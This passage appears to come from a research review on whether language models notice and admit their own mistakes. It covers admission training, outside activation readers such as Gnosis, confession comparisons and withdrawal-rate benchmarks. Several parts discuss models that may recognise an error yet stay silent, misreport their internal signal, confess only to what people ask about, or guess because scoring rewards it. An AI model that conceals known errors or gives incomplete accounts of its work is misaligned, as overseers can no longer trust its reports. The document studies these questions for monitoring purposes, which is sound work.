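These differences make it risky to infer what a model registers from what it admits. Feng and colleagues found that the models nearly always reached a point where they could have begun an admission. The researchers could not tell whether a silent model had missed its error or had recognised it and not said so. Inserting the paragraph break that came before admissions in the training examples made admissions more common, but adding a message that a verifier had found the answer wrong did not make them more consistent. At least some of the silence therefore came from the format of the reply.

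The researchers made admissions more consistent by penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed attempts. With this penalty, the small models solved fewer puzzles, though 7-billion-parameter models solved slightly more.

### Better access or better prediction

Training could improve a model's reports of its own errors by connecting them to a signal it already computes. It could also teach the model which kinds of answer tend to be wrong, so that it predicts its errors as an outsider would. Both methods may produce the same reports on familiar questions. On unfamiliar ones, the existing signal might still work, while a learned prediction has little relevant training data behind it.

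*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* provides the best evidence for access. It reports that internal belief still guided retraction after researchers fine-tuned the models, so training had apparently not replaced the existing assessment with an unrelated rule. Feng and colleagues' results on a grid puzzle suggest new learning instead. Their models had rarely checked their answers or declared failures, but began to do both after the team added examples of checking to the training data.

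Predictions about a model can be fairly accurate without access to its internal state. Xiao and colleagues' small model, trained on other models' records, judged Llama's answers from the text better than Llama did when asked. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) examines models' reports about their behaviour, such as how often they flatter users. When a model had only an abstract description of a situation, its predictions about itself had an average correlation of 0.04 with what it did. When it was asked about AI assistants in general, the correlation was 0.16. The little that these models reported correctly seems to have come from general knowledge about assistants.

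The way researchers label training data can also favour prediction. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains models that carry out tasks in many steps. In one version, every step of a recorded attempt is labelled with the final outcome, so a sound early step in a failed attempt counts as a failure. A model trained on these labels learns to predict failure, which may be useful but is different from noticing that something has already gone wrong.

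Barak and colleagues suggest comparing a model's confessions about its own work with its confessions about another model's work. While confessing, a model can draw on the hidden states from its own original answer, but not on those from another model's answer. If its confessions about its own work were more accurate, and both sets of work were equally easy to judge, that would be evidence that it has access to its own earlier states. Researchers could also remove the earlier signal after training and see whether the reports get worse. Neither experiment has been done for confessions.

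### Reading activations from outside

Developers can also estimate whether an answer is correct without relying on the model's own report. In *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025) trained Gnosis, a network of about 5 million parameters, on answers marked right or wrong. Gnosis reads a language model's final-layer hidden states and attention patterns to estimate the chance that a new answer is correct. This takes about 25 milliseconds, even for long answers.

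For a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, Gnosis reached an AUROC of 0.95 on competition mathematics, 0.87 on trivia and 0.80 on academic questions. A probe on the final answer token reached 0.86, 0.71 and 0.69. The test left out responses without a valid final answer, so Gnosis was not just detecting unfinished solutions. But the scores compare answers to different questions, so Gnosis may have succeeded partly by detecting which questions were hard. Gemini 2.5 Pro, judging the text alone, did better than Gnosis on this model's trivia answers (0.90) and on the mathematics answers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, where it scored 0.92 and Gnosis scored 0.85.

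Gnosis is not self-report, although Ghasemabadi and Niu call it a self-awareness mechanism. The language model's weights stay the same, the model never receives the score, and it would state the same confidence if Gnosis were switched off. The reader can even be trained on a different model. One trained on a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored math answers from a related 4-billion-parameter model with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.96 for a reader trained on the larger model itself.

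This independence helps if a model misreports its own signal or cannot access it, because an outside reader can still flag the error. Gnosis could do this early, coming close to its best accuracy after 40% of an answer. But it gives only a score and doesn't identify the faulty step. It also needs access to the hidden states, and it works less well when the models' writing styles differ, such as when one reasons at length and another answers directly.

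A self-report can describe what went wrong, and an ordinary user can ask for one. It can also cover things the developer did not plan for, if somebody asks. Barak and colleagues warn that a model might confess honestly to what people ask about but not to what they didn't know to ask about.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a method that falls between the two. A small set of extra weights is off while the model answers and on while it reviews the answer. The review is in words, like a confession, but training the review cannot change how the model answers.

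### How often released models stand by wrong answers

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, tested 20 leading models in spring 2026. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it. Cacioli's main measure is the share of wrong answers withdrawn minus the share of right answers withdrawn, averaged over five groups of tasks:

| Model | Difference in withdrawal rates (percentage points) |
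|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +39.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +31.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | +27.9 |
| GLM-5 | +14.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −1.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 97% of its answers, whether they were right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91% to 99% of its answers, even though nearly all of them were right. On six trick questions, 17 of the 20 models got every one wrong, and they kept and bet on all of those answers.

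The ranking is less reliable than it looks because accurate models have few wrong answers to withdraw. Sonnet's accuracy on one group of 88 tasks implies that it made only two errors. Its difference on that group was +93 points, which accounts for almost half of its average if the five groups are weighted equally. Gemini 3.1 Pro seems to have made only one error in each of two groups.

The measure also depends on the model's threshold for withdrawing an answer. At a d′ of 2, a model with no bias toward keeping or withdrawing answers withdraws 84% of its wrong answers and 16% of its right ones, a difference of 68 points. A model with the same d′ but a much higher threshold might score only 7 points. Gemini's score near zero could therefore mean that it had no signal of its errors, or that it had one but almost never acted on it.

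Counting how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer does not show whether it can recognize what it doesn't know. If a test gives no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing raises the expected score however small the chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, guessing raises the expected score only when that chance is above 50%. OpenAI notes that some training datasets reward a confident guess more than an admission of uncertainty, so a model may guess often because of how developers scored it rather than because it cannot tell what it doesn't know. A low rate of guessing doesn't settle the question either, since a model that declined at random would also guess less.

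In one of Cacioli's tasks, models could answer directly for full credit, take a hint for half credit or decline for a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 answered directly 98.6% of the time, which Cacioli interprets as a failure to adjust to difficulty. But answering directly is the best choice whenever a model is more than 50% likely to be right, and Sonnet earned 91% of the available credit. To find out whether such a model registers its few errors, researchers would have to vary the rewards and compare its right and wrong attempts at the same question. Only the developers of closed models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini can also test those models' hidden states.
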